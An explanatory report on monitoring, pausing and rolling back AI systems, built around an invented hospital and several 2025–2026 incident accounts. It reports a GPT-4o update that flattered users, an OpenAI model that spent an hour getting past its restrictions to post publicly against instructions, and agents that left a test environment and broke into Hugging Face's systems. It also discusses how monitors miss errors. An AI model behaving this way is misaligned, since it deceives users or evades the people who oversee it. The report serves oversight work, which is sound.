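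Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation. An agent that causes the most severe harm (weight 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that causes slight harm (weight 0.25) in 4%. Operators should therefore look at frequency and severity separately, which the paper's measurements allow. The paper also leaves safety out of its overall average.

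### Checking before, during or after an action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a person. According to the report, the need for such monitoring depends on the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing its own tools. The report classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. The examples are illustrative, and the report's summary gives no measured failure rates.

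This example uses invented figures to compare the hospital's options. Suppose that 5 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions would harm a patient, and that 2 of those 5 are letters. A person takes two minutes to check an action and recognises 90% of the harmful ones they check. An automated monitor flags 30 actions a day, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, and holds each flagged action until a person decides whether to allow it.

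| Check | Staff time a day | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful letters sent | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every action first | 33 hours | 4.5 | 0.2 | Everything |
| Live monitor | 1 hour | 3.6 | 0.56 | Flagged actions |
| A person samples 50 actions the next day | 1.7 hours | 0 | 2 | Nothing |
| A person reviews all letters first, with the live monitor on the rest | 7.5 hours | 4.0 | 0.2 | Letters and flagged actions |

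Full review would take more than four people, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Reviewing only the letters adds about 6.5 hours of work a day to what the live monitor requires and stops 0.36 more harmful letters a day, or one for every 18 hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the letter could do. Stopping a letter that gives the wrong car park hardly justifies the time, but stopping one that tells a patient with a suspected tumour that no scan is needed probably does.

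The hospital could also make the action easier to reverse by holding all letters until the evening. A slower monitor would then have time to stop them, and staff who discover a fault at noon could withdraw the whole batch. The figures for the live monitor assume that it finishes before the action takes effect. If it runs five minutes behind, it can't stop a letter that leaves immediately.

Sampling actions after they are completed doesn't stop any of them, but the hospital still needs to do it to find out what the monitor misses. With the monitor running, reviewing a daily sample of 50 completed actions would find one of the remaining harmful ones about every 15 days. That is too slow for an alarm, but over a few months it would show whether the monitor works much worse than expected.

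Alerts have their own costs. In the example, 26 of the 30 flags are false alarms, so the person who reviews them will get used to approving whatever the agent proposes. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout. They recommend monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily, instead of spreading the same effort over every agent. (Srikumar is also an author of the Partnership on AI report, so the two are not independent.)

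A similar approach can sharply reduce computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations in model outputs originally added 23% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on the small share it flags. As in a risk-weighted audit, the unflagged share still needs some random checks.

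An organisation needs both to limit what its agents can do and to monitor them. One way to limit an agent is to run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to other systems. Some engineers prefer such limits to monitoring, but Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits depend on somebody having predicted the failures, and that monitoring is for the rest. Having both is especially important for irreversible actions, because a limit still works if the monitor is slow.

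Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the hospital stops its agent after the agent has cancelled a patient's appointment but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no appointment. The agent should therefore book the new appointment before cancelling the old one, and whoever stops the agent needs a list of its unfinished tasks.

### When the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses

In live monitoring at this scale, one model usually checks another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Those experiments studied agents working in a network, so we can only infer, though plausibly, that a monitor built on the agent's model will tend to overlook the agent's mistakes.

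The hospital could easily miss this. Suppose it tested the monitor on errors that staff had planted, and the monitor caught 80% of them. The agent's real errors may be different. If the agent misreads an abbreviation in a report and cancels the wrong scan, a monitor that misreads it the same way won't flag the mistake. If the monitor catches only 40% of the agent's own errors, it stops 1.8 harmful actions a day instead of 3.6. The hospital should test the monitor on real errors that people found by other means, such as complaints and random samples. The safety scores of Rabanser and colleagues need the same check, because a language model judges whether each run broke the rules.

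A monitor based on a different model may help, but some of the best checks need no model. For example, the booking software can block the cancellation of an urgent scan unless a new date has been set. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its permissions like those of an untrusted account. The restrictions belong in separate software that the agent cannot override.

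Researchers can also use their knowledge of the subject to make simple checks. A researcher in the fly laboratory plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent shifted all its labels by one video frame.

### April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

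Company reports on three incidents show how these problems play out in practice. The first concerns an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this sequence:

- **Before release:** The automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these signals and launched.
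- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI released the update to all users.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

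OpenAI took its first protective step, giving the model new instructions, more than three days after the release began. The instructions reduced the harm while OpenAI carried out the slower rollback, which was complete about five days after the release began. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fast response left a very large number of people exposed.

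The evaluations did not detect the fault because none of those required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had anticipated the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy.

A less obvious flaw in the A/B test was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a training signal. OpenAI later said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Training the model to earn users' approval therefore made it likely to pass the test, and a larger test would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

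OpenAI afterwards said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers, and announce even small updates.

### August and September 2025: three faults in Claude

Anthropic's case took much longer to resolve, although nobody had changed the model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude overlapped.

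| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault starts sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts |
| Early August | Users report worse answers, but the reports look like normal variation |
| 25 and 26 August | Two software changes introduce the other faults. One sometimes puts stray characters, such as Thai script, into English answers. The other exposes a hidden bug in how the system selects the next word |
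| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share traffic worsens the routing fault, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change that caused the stray characters |
| 4 September | Anthropic begins releasing a fix for the routing and reverses the word-selection change for one model |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverses the word-selection change for a second model |
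| 16 September | The routing fix is complete on Anthropic's own platform |

Persistent complaints led Anthropic to open an investigation in late August. Anthropic began fixing the routing fault 30 days after it started and finished the fix on its own platform after 42 days. The stray characters lasted only eight days, probably because they were easier to recognise. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, reported that the company had found all the causes and applied a remedy for each. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September.

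Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a broken version could still score well. Symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic also released changes to small groups first, but this did not expose the faults.

A fault like the first one is hard to detect in an average over all requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of answers are normally poor, but half of the answers to misrouted requests are. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share of poor answers from 5% to 5.36%, and the company would need to grade more than 20,000 answers to detect the rise reliably. If it graded answers from each type of server separately, ten answers from the affected type would usually be enough.

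The average also understates how many people were affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Some had many more because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same wrong server.

The word-selection fault shows how a repair can remove a safeguard. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, which was reasonable because the reversal had little downside.

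Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty word-selection method with a slightly less efficient one. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### 2026: OpenAI pauses a model that works for days

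In the third case, an agent acted against its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company and found problems that its evaluations had missed.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public posting. The model spent about an hour getting past its restrictions and then posted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries. A monitor that noticed the attempts during that hour could have prevented the public posting.

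Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, so evaluations designed for shorter tasks were unlikely to reveal this persistence. Many existing controls also checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model but does not say when or for how long, so outsiders cannot compare how quickly it acted with the other two cases. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI had turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and given users a better view of what the model was doing. It had also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. But the user also wants the task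 finished, so somebody else should make that decision for severe alerts.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the missed actions were all of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model may not have misbehaved in every replay. If, for example, the model misbehaved in 6 of 20 replays and the monitor caught all six, the formula used earlier for failure-free trials would give a 95% lower bound on the detection rate of only about 61%.

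The severity ratings may also understate the risk if they reflect only what happened. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, had it not timed out. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since access was restored. It also says the monitor was deliberately conservative at first and that it has been tuning it to interrupt less.

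### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places many of the key events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's long-horizon report appeared a week later and does not mention the breach. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the report's claim about serious circumvention concerned the restored internal deployment, while the breach began in testing. A monitor on one deployment does not protect against agents running elsewhere.

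Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their testing environments. In the earlier product d × t × c, both detection (d) and timely action (t) fell short.

Containment also depended on people outside OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered its responsibility after an internal investigation, when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. An organisation that runs agents should therefore be able to trace outside activity to its own systems quickly and give outsiders a way to reach someone with the authority to stop the agents.

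OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating threats must be robust and independent of one another. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident at OpenAI's request. Fortune notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review does not independently establish what happened to the warnings in the weeks before.

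### What a 2023 proposal anticipated

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had already proposed several of these responses. It argued that testing before release would miss some dangerous behaviour, so developers should prepare a range of responses between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The table approximately matches the paper's five classes of response to what OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026.

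| Class of response | Examples in the proposal | Closest action in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Limited internal access to the long-horizon model |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts, tool calls or the number of users | None in the three company reports |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten memory, restrict autonomy | New instructions for GPT-4o, and a monitor that pauses long sessions |
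| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes uses, restrict tools | Narrower access to code execution after the Hugging Face incident |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, forbid its return without review | The pause of the long-horizon model |

Rollback was the main remedy in both 2025 cases, but it is not one of the five classes. O'Brien and colleagues treat it as a fallback to offer customers while the newer model is unavailable. The 2025 withdrawals were relatively easy, perhaps because users still had a working model. In earlier cases, companies withdrew products entirely. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them.

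The proposal also calls for thresholds set in advance. Some would trigger automatic action when people would be too slow, and others an emergency meeting. None of the three company reports describes such a threshold. In each case, staff judged that the evidence had become strong enough to act on. OpenAI's new monitor is closer to the proposal because it can pause a session without waiting for a person.

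O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people might have the authority to stop a system. They base this on the cord that any worker on Toyota's production lines can pull to halt production. Under such a rule, the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o could have delayed its launch until somebody investigated. The rule would also cause some needless delays, which an organisation would have to accept without punishing the people responsible.

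They worried that lost customers, legal risks and competition would discourage developers from acting. These cases are a weak test of that worry because the companies acted after problems had appeared. OpenAI did accept substantial disruption to its work in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, and that many remained paused until it could move them to safer environments.

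The proposal covers models that customers reach through a developer's own service, but not models whose files anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw those. It gives little attention to what happens before release. Both 2026 incidents occurred during that period, in internal use and testing, when blocking customers or capping their prompts would have had no effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accordingly describes strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The policy for stopping agents that can reach outside systems has to be in force from the first test run.

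## Turning the policy into duties, staffing and legal compliance

A policy protects people only if someone knows it is their job to carry it out. Suppose an alarm sounds in the invented hospital at 6 p.m. on Friday, but only the head of radiology may respond, and they are away until 8 a.m. on Monday. The degraded model then runs for another 62 hours. It misses 8 more urgent images a day than a healthy model, so the wait adds about 21 misses that a better alarm would not have prevented.

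### What a written policy contains

A usable policy has eight entries for each signal. This is how the hospital might fill them in for its chart of missed cases:

| Entry | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Signal | CUSUM chart of misses among verified urgent cases |
| Threshold | The sum reaches 8 |
| Action | Radiologists read every routine image the same day, and a technician checks the scanner |
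| Deadline | Second readings start within four hours of the alarm, on any day of the week |
| Person with authority | Head of radiology, or the duty radiologist if the head does not answer within 30 minutes |
| Fallback | If second readings cannot start in time, the duty radiologist turns the sorting off. Radiologists then read images in order of arrival, after those that the requesting doctors marked urgent |
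| Conditions for resuming | Staff have repaired the cause, and verified cases support a miss rate below 8% |
| Review date | Every six months, and before any change to the model, the scanners or the criteria for urgency |

The duty radiologist needs real authority and protection from blame if the alarm turns out to be false. Otherwise they will spend the four hours trying to reach the head of radiology.

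The conditions for resuming prevent staff from ending an expensive measure just because the alarms have stopped. A restarted chart takes 0.9 days on average to detect a degraded model, so one day without an alarm is weak evidence of a repair. If the repair has worked, confirming a miss rate below 8% with the betting method described earlier takes five or six days, so the hospital should budget for second readings for that long.

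### Staff capacity as a limit

The action in the table also has to be feasible. If a second reading takes one minute, rereading 900 images takes 15 hours, and one radiologist can reread only 480 in an eight-hour day. The radiologist could start with the 180 borderline images, which contain 80% of the misses in the earlier example, and then reread 300 of the other 720. That would cover about 88% of the misses, but only 53% if the fault spreads them evenly over all the routine images. The policy should state which images come first when there isn't time to reread them all.

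Bursts of alerts are harder to staff for than steady work. The monitor on the hospital's booking agent normally flags 30 actions a day, 4 of them harmful. Suppose reviewers can handle 40 alerts a day, and one day a month a fault raises the total to 120, 64 of them harmful. Reviewers have enough capacity for the monthly average of 33 alerts a day, but on the day of the fault they can examine at most a third of the alerts.

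The outcome depends on how the software handles the other 80. If it releases any action still unreviewed by the evening, about 43 harmful actions go out. The monthly report would still show that staff reviewed 92% of alerts on the day they arrived. If the software holds those actions, 80 bookings and letters wait. Reviewers can handle only 10 more alerts than usual each day, so the backlog takes eight days to clear. Reviewers could also rush through all 120 alerts, spending 40 seconds on each instead of two minutes.

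A policy can perform well on average and still fail when it is most needed, because the fault that causes the harm also overwhelms the people who are supposed to stop it. The expected detection rate in the formula 1 − dtc does not reflect this unless someone measures it under the load that a fault creates.

The hospital can solve most of the problem with an overload rule, such as pausing the agent when the monitor has flagged more than 50 actions in a day. If the 120 alerts arrive evenly over ten hours, the agent pauses after a little over four hours. Without a fault, the count would exceed 50 about once in nine years if alerts are independent. A limit of 40, equal to the reviewers' capacity, would pause the agent about once a month even without a fault. During a pause, staff have to make the remaining bookings by hand, so the policy must assign that work. Grouping alerts by cause also helps,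 since 90 alerts from one software fault may need only one decision.

### Evidence on alert fatigue and overreliance

Alert fatigue and automation bias can each make human review weaker than it looks. Alert fatigue occurs when people stop responding because they receive too many alerts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong.

A widely used sepsis model shows how much work alerts can create. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined records of 38,455 hospital stays at one US centre. At the threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The study was retrospective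 and did not measure how staff reacted to the alerts.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is a retrospective study of 112 primary care clinicians who used software with conventional reminders, not machine learning. For each additional reminder during a visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30%. Repeated reminders for the same patient also lowered acceptance. But the clinicians' response to newly introduced alerts did not decline over the months, which suggests that the number and repetition of alerts matter more than familiarity. An organisation that adds a chart for every subgroup should count this loss of attention as a drawback, along with the false alarms.

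In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly, and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 46% and 20%. Radiologists may be more or less careful in ordinary practice than in an experiment, but a drop this large means that a radiologist's usual accuracy is a poor estimate of how many of the model's errors they will catch.

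The hospital's second reading has the same weakness, because the radiologists know that the model classified every image in the routine queue as not urgent. The hospital could mix in some images from the urgent queue and hide the model's marks, so that the radiologists can't tell how the model classified each image.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, warns that automation bias may get worse when a radiologist is tired or when too few radiologists are available to supervise the AI. This is expert opinion, without measurements to support it. If the warning is right, a burst of alerts reduces both the number of cases people review and the quality of each review.

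Relying on AI can also weaken the fallback by making staff worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It still gives hospitals a reason to have radiologists practise without the model, since they would have to work without it during any suspension.

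### Testing the monitoring

If an alarm has never sounded, the system may be healthy or the alarm may be broken. Staff can test the alarm by planting errors, holding drills and cutting off the data.

**Seeded errors** are known mistakes that testers insert to see whether the monitoring finds them. The simplest test feeds invented results into a copy of the hospital's chart, which should give no alarm after four misses in a row and raise one at the fifth. This checks the software but not the people. A fuller test places stored urgent images in the routine queue and counts how many the radiologists find. These images are marked in the software so that they never enter a real patient's record.

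A small number of successes is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If the radiologists find all of 20 planted images, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate is 86%. If they find 18, it is about 72%. To show a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, they would have to find 59 in a row, which takes about 12 weeks at one planted image per working day. Radiologists should not know which images are planted, and some should arrive on busy days, because a test on a quiet morning doesn't measure detection during a burst. As with the monitor for the booking agent, planted errors may also be easier to find than the model's own.

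Drills test the response to an alarm. Someone triggers a test alarm at an inconvenient time, such as Friday evening, and records when the duty radiologist answers and when second readings could have started. If 3 of 12 drills miss the four-hour deadline, the hospital's estimated chance of acting in time after an alarm is 75%, however reliable the chart is. Some drills should include turning the sorting off and on again, because people may not discover until then that the deputy's account lacks permission to do it.

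**Simulated outages** test whether the monitoring can distinguish a model with no misses from a loss of data. If a tester cuts the feed that delivers verified results, the chart receives no misses and stays flat, as it would with a perfect model. The hospital can detect such an outage with a second rule that raises an alert if fewer than 25 verified urgent cases arrive in a day. With an average of 50 a day, a count that low would almost never happen by chance.

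The person who runs these tests should not be the one whose work they assess. US bank regulators call this task "effective challenge" in their guidance on models, and say the challenger needs expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

### When evidence stops being valid

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. A new model version makes old results doubtful, and a changed prompt, a new data source, or permission for an agent to use another tool can do the same. An organisation will soon run out of staff if it repeats every test after every change, but if it repeats none, it will rely on evidence about a system it no longer runs.

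In *R-BED*, a preprint dated 5 November 2026, Srivastava proposes a middle course. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the exact configuration that testers examined, a review date, an expiry date, and a list of what the result depends on. When something changes, only the evidence that depends on it loses its validity. In the hospital, such a record might look like this:

| Evidence | New model version | Scanner update | End of full routine reading |
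|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses 4% of urgent images | Expires | Expires | Remains valid, but staff can no longer renew it the same way |
| Doctors mark 75% of urgent cases | Check again | Remains valid | Check again |
| The chart sounds an alarm when it should | Remains valid | Remains valid | Expires |
| Second readings start within four hours | Remains valid | Remains valid | Expires |

The last entry expires because radiologists who no longer read the routine queue may have taken on other duties, so the old drills are weak evidence of how fast they could return.

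The savings can be large for an agent. If the vendor replaces the model every month, the hospital needs 12 runs of 299 failure-free trials, or 3,588 trials a year, to keep a bound of 1% on the rate of wrong bookings. But if a change affects only the template for letters, and separate software handles the bookings, the hospital doesn't need to repeat the booking trials. This relies on someone knowing the dependencies. If nobody realises that the letter template and the booking instructions share a prompt, the record will still list the booking trials as valid when they no longer are. The fixed expiry date limits how long this mistake can last.

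Srivastava makes these records part of a larger method with thirteen categories of evidence: six for technical failure, four for controls and three for consequences. Strong evidence in one group cannot make up for missing evidence in another, and the method does not combine them into a score. A human reviewer counts as a control only if they have the information, time, competence, authority and independence to intervene. Monitoring effort depends on how bad the consequences could be, and the monitors themselves need independent testing. After an incident, staff add it to the test scenarios and withdraw the evidence it contradicted. A system whose failures could be severe or irreversible keeps its high-consequence rating even if it has good safeguards, so an organisation cannot use untested controls to avoid the strict rules.

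The method is one independent researcher's untested proposal. Srivastava demonstrates it on an invented agent that issues refunds, says that most of its components are standard practice, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. He does not claim that it improves decisions. A record can satisfy every rule while the system remains unsafe. Until someone compares organisations that use the method with others that do not, the dated list of dependencies is the part most worth copying, because it takes little work and makes sense without the rest.

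### The European Union's AI Act

The law limits which policies an organisation may choose. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risk. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still complies with the Act. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. The article sets no thresholds or alarm rules, but a policy like the hospital's can supply them.

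The high-risk duties had not started to apply by December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment.
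- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the second group. It adds that the dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The first of those standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The hospital's X-ray model would probably fall under the 2028 date. But Annex III also lists systems for emergency patient triage, so a hospital that uses its model for this purpose should check whether the earlier date applies.

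Article 72 is not in the sections that lawmakers postponed. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed, so in practice the duty should start on the same dates as those rules. Medical device manufacturers must still monitor their products after sale during the delay, because the EU's medical device law already requires it.

The amendment also removes the requirement that providers follow a European Commission template for the plan, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. This makes it easier to fit the plan to the system, but also easier to write a vague one.

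A hospital that buys its model is a deployer and will have its own duties. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. The policy therefore needs a legal contact as well as a duty radiologist, and a threshold beyond which second readings are no longer enough.

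According to Legal 500, systems in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. This could discourage owners from improving old models. The Act reduces this problem for systems that continue to learn. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification that would require a new assessment.

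### The US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, once the FDA authorises it, make the changes it describes without another submission.

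FDA guidance, which the agency finalised for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model and judge its performance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A plan for an X-ray model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it misses no more than 5% of urgent cases in a set of test images. The manufacturer would ordinarily need a new submission to add a disease that the model was never authorised to detect, however well the new version performed.

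Under such a plan, a manufacturer must decide in advance what a good update is, much as a written policy sets out in advance how to handle an alarm. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so it doesn't give the hospital permission to retrain a purchased device. The hospital's policy should therefore rely on actions the hospital controls, such as second readings or turning the sorting off, and on asking the manufacturer for a repair. The plan is also poorly suited to emergencies caused by unexpected faults, because the manufacturer could not have described the necessary change beforehand.

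### The US rules for banks

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on models on 17 April 2026. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers statistical models and AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that answers customers and changes their accounts. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

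The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. Under the guidance, each bank sets its own thresholds. When a model no longer performs as expected, the bank's policy on deterioration determines whether staff adjust the model's output, change the model or rebuild it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also ask banks to consider risks across models that share data or assumptions, since these models could fail together.

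The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 4 November, the agency issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. It covers the agents that the April guidance left out but doesn't set rules for them. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks do not have to assess themselves against the framework, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

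According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), an agent that can start payments may pose more risk than a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Under the framework, examiners may consider whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A single validation may also not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with its prompts, model updates or a vendor's modifications. A bank that buys an agent therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce such changes, or it will not know when its validation is out of date.

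National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists further considerations, including testing the controls, keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, and having procedures to suspend a system or reverse what it did. It recommends that banks hold tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to an invented AI incident. Examiners may already expect answers on these points. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators were asking banks how they limit and monitor their agents and how they would shut them down.
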